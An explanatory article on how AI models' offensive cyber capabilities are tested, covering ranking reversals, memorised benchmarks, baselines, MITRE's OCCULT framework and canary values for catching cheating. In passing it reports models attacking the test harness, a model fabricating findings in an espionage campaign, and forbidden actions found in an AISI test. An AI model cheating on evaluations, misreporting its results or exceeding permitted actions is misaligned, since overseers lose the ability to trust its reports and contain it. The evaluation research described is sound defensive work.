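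The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the American consultancy Booz Allen, ranks models in a "Cyber Weapon Index". According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80, Grok-4.5 scored 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46. Adding inexpensive software then overturned the ranking. The first ranking therefore held only for one particular setup, and it was a poor guide to which model would be most dangerous when used by a competent attacker.

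Testers also need to state whether safeguards were enabled, because a low score with safeguards on may show only that the model refused, as two agents did in the ARTEMIS study.

### Fresh tasks

A model can do well on an old test because it remembers the answers, as ExploitBench showed within four months. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) also warns that researchers kept using collections of simulated intrusions from the 1990s for more than a decade, although these were obsolete within two years.

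Abdelnabi and colleagues propose updating security tests the way statisticians update the basket of goods in a consumer price index. But if the tasks change, a higher score may mean only that the new tasks are easier, so they suggest keeping some stable tasks alongside the new ones. Irregular addresses this problem by rerunning the older model on the same version of the test as the newer one.

New tasks can also make a test less realistic. Testers often choose flaws that became public after a model's training ended, but Happe and Cito point out that company networks are full of old equipment with old weaknesses. They suggest keeping the old weaknesses and changing the names, passwords and file locations each time. Testers who do this have to check that no new name belongs to a real company, because a name clash contributed to the incidents in Irregular's tests.

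### A baseline

A score means little without something to compare it with. Epoch AI examined 21 organisations, many of which had used Mythos Preview to search their software. The number of serious flaws they published was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Part of the rise may have come from more searching rather than a better model, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the programme. An earlier model with the same budget would have been the right comparison.

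The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came closer to making that comparison. They had already searched their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview would add as little elsewhere.

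A weak baseline can make an AI system look better than it is. Happe and Cito mention a common web-scanning program that, in one of its modes, stops after a minute by default, so beating it in that mode proves very little. Human professionals are a more meaningful baseline, although nobody can repeat their performance exactly.

### Records checked for rule-breaking

The skill a hacking test measures is also the skill a model needs to cheat on it. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test's own systems must be more secure than the target, or attacking the test may be easier than solving it. They recommend hiding random values, known as canaries, where a solver has no legitimate reason to look. If a canary turns up in a model's output, the model's score is not trustworthy.

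Models can also earn credit by accident. The same paper gives a hypothetical example in which an agent writes a faulty program to test its target. The program crashes, and the automatic scoring counts the crash as the discovery of a flaw in the target. Only someone who examines what the agent did would notice the mistake.

Booz Allen based its scores on evidence in the network logs rather than the models' own reports. This is a sensible precaution, because Claude often fabricated findings during the 2025 espionage campaign. But logs are useful only if someone reads them, and AISI found the forbidden actions in its July test only when it investigated after a security alert.

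AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after that incident. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around 1 October, after the first phase of its security changes. Siddik recommends that testers also list every tool, password and outgoing connection available to an agent, and test the connections before a run. Testing them might have revealed the open connections in Irregular's environment.

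### Separate scores for getting in and moving on

On AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 scored 16.1% at attacking web applications from outside and 31.7% at spreading through a network from a foothold. These scores can't be multiplied to estimate how often a complete attack would succeed, because the first is an average over many flaws and an attacker needs only one way in.

Separate scores matter because real attackers can often skip the first stage by using a stolen password. The Next Web reports that Claude Mythos gained administrator control on every attempt when Booz Allen gave it an employee's login details. It also succeeded without them, while every other model failed that test. A company that knew only about the test without login details might think itself safe from the other models, without knowing what they could do with a stolen password. The misconfiguration on Zero Energy left a similar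 gap because it let the models skip the outer boundary.

Scoring individual steps gives still more detail, but such scores were available for only six of the 18 systems in Happe and Cito's review. A list of expected steps can miss real progress if a model uses a newer tool or takes another route. Happe and Cito therefore advise testers to define each step by the result the attacker reaches, not the command used to reach it.

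### MITRE's OCCULT framework

MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the US government, made an early attempt to connect tests with real operations. It began the work in spring 2024, when most tests of models' cyber skills were one-off or covered a single skill. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) set out a framework for building tests around real attackers' tactics and tried it with three sets of tests.

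One set of tests consisted of multiple-choice questions about attack methods. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered more than 90% of them correctly, which no model had done before. This showed that the model knew the subject but not that it could carry out an attack, and an attacker can look up such facts. In another set, models acted as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a computer network. Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral models did much better than earlier models. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable.

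MITRE's researchers presented OCCULT in Las Vegas in August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. They wanted to measure how well a model performed an attack, how it adapted, and what traces it left for defenders to find. Many tests still don't measure those traces. The researchers planned to cover more models, share their tools and perhaps set up a centre for evaluating cyber agents. *CritBench* (2026), a later framework for testing models on the digital substations of power grids, cites OCCULT.

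In July 2025 Ukrainian officials reported that the Russian group APT28 had used LameHug, malware that relied on a language model for some of its commands. MITRE's Gianpaolo Russo said his team had built a nearly identical prototype in the laboratory. He also called LameHug fairly primitive, because people had scripted its overall behaviour. The resemblance suggests that researchers can anticipate a method of attack, though not how often attackers will use it or how much damage it will do.

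### Do ranges overstate or understate the danger?

Some sceptics think test results exaggerate the threat. According to Epoch AI, they point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of them had relied on scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. On a combined index that included harder tests, the later version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. But the index mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws, so it does not refute the broader objection that such scores are a poor measure of danger.

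*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes that objection in its title. Siddik agrees that these tests do not estimate real-world risk, and adds that their scores cannot be compared directly because the tests use different tasks, supporting software and definitions of success.

Booz Allen argues the opposite, that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers use a model with other software and tools. The company has a business interest in this conclusion, but the reversal of its own ranking supports it.

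These positions are compatible, because the same test can overstate the danger by leaving out defenders and understate it by using a small budget and basic software. A success rate also doesn't show how many targets attackers will try, and attackers who try enough of them can get into many organisations even if most attempts fail, as Storm-0940 did.
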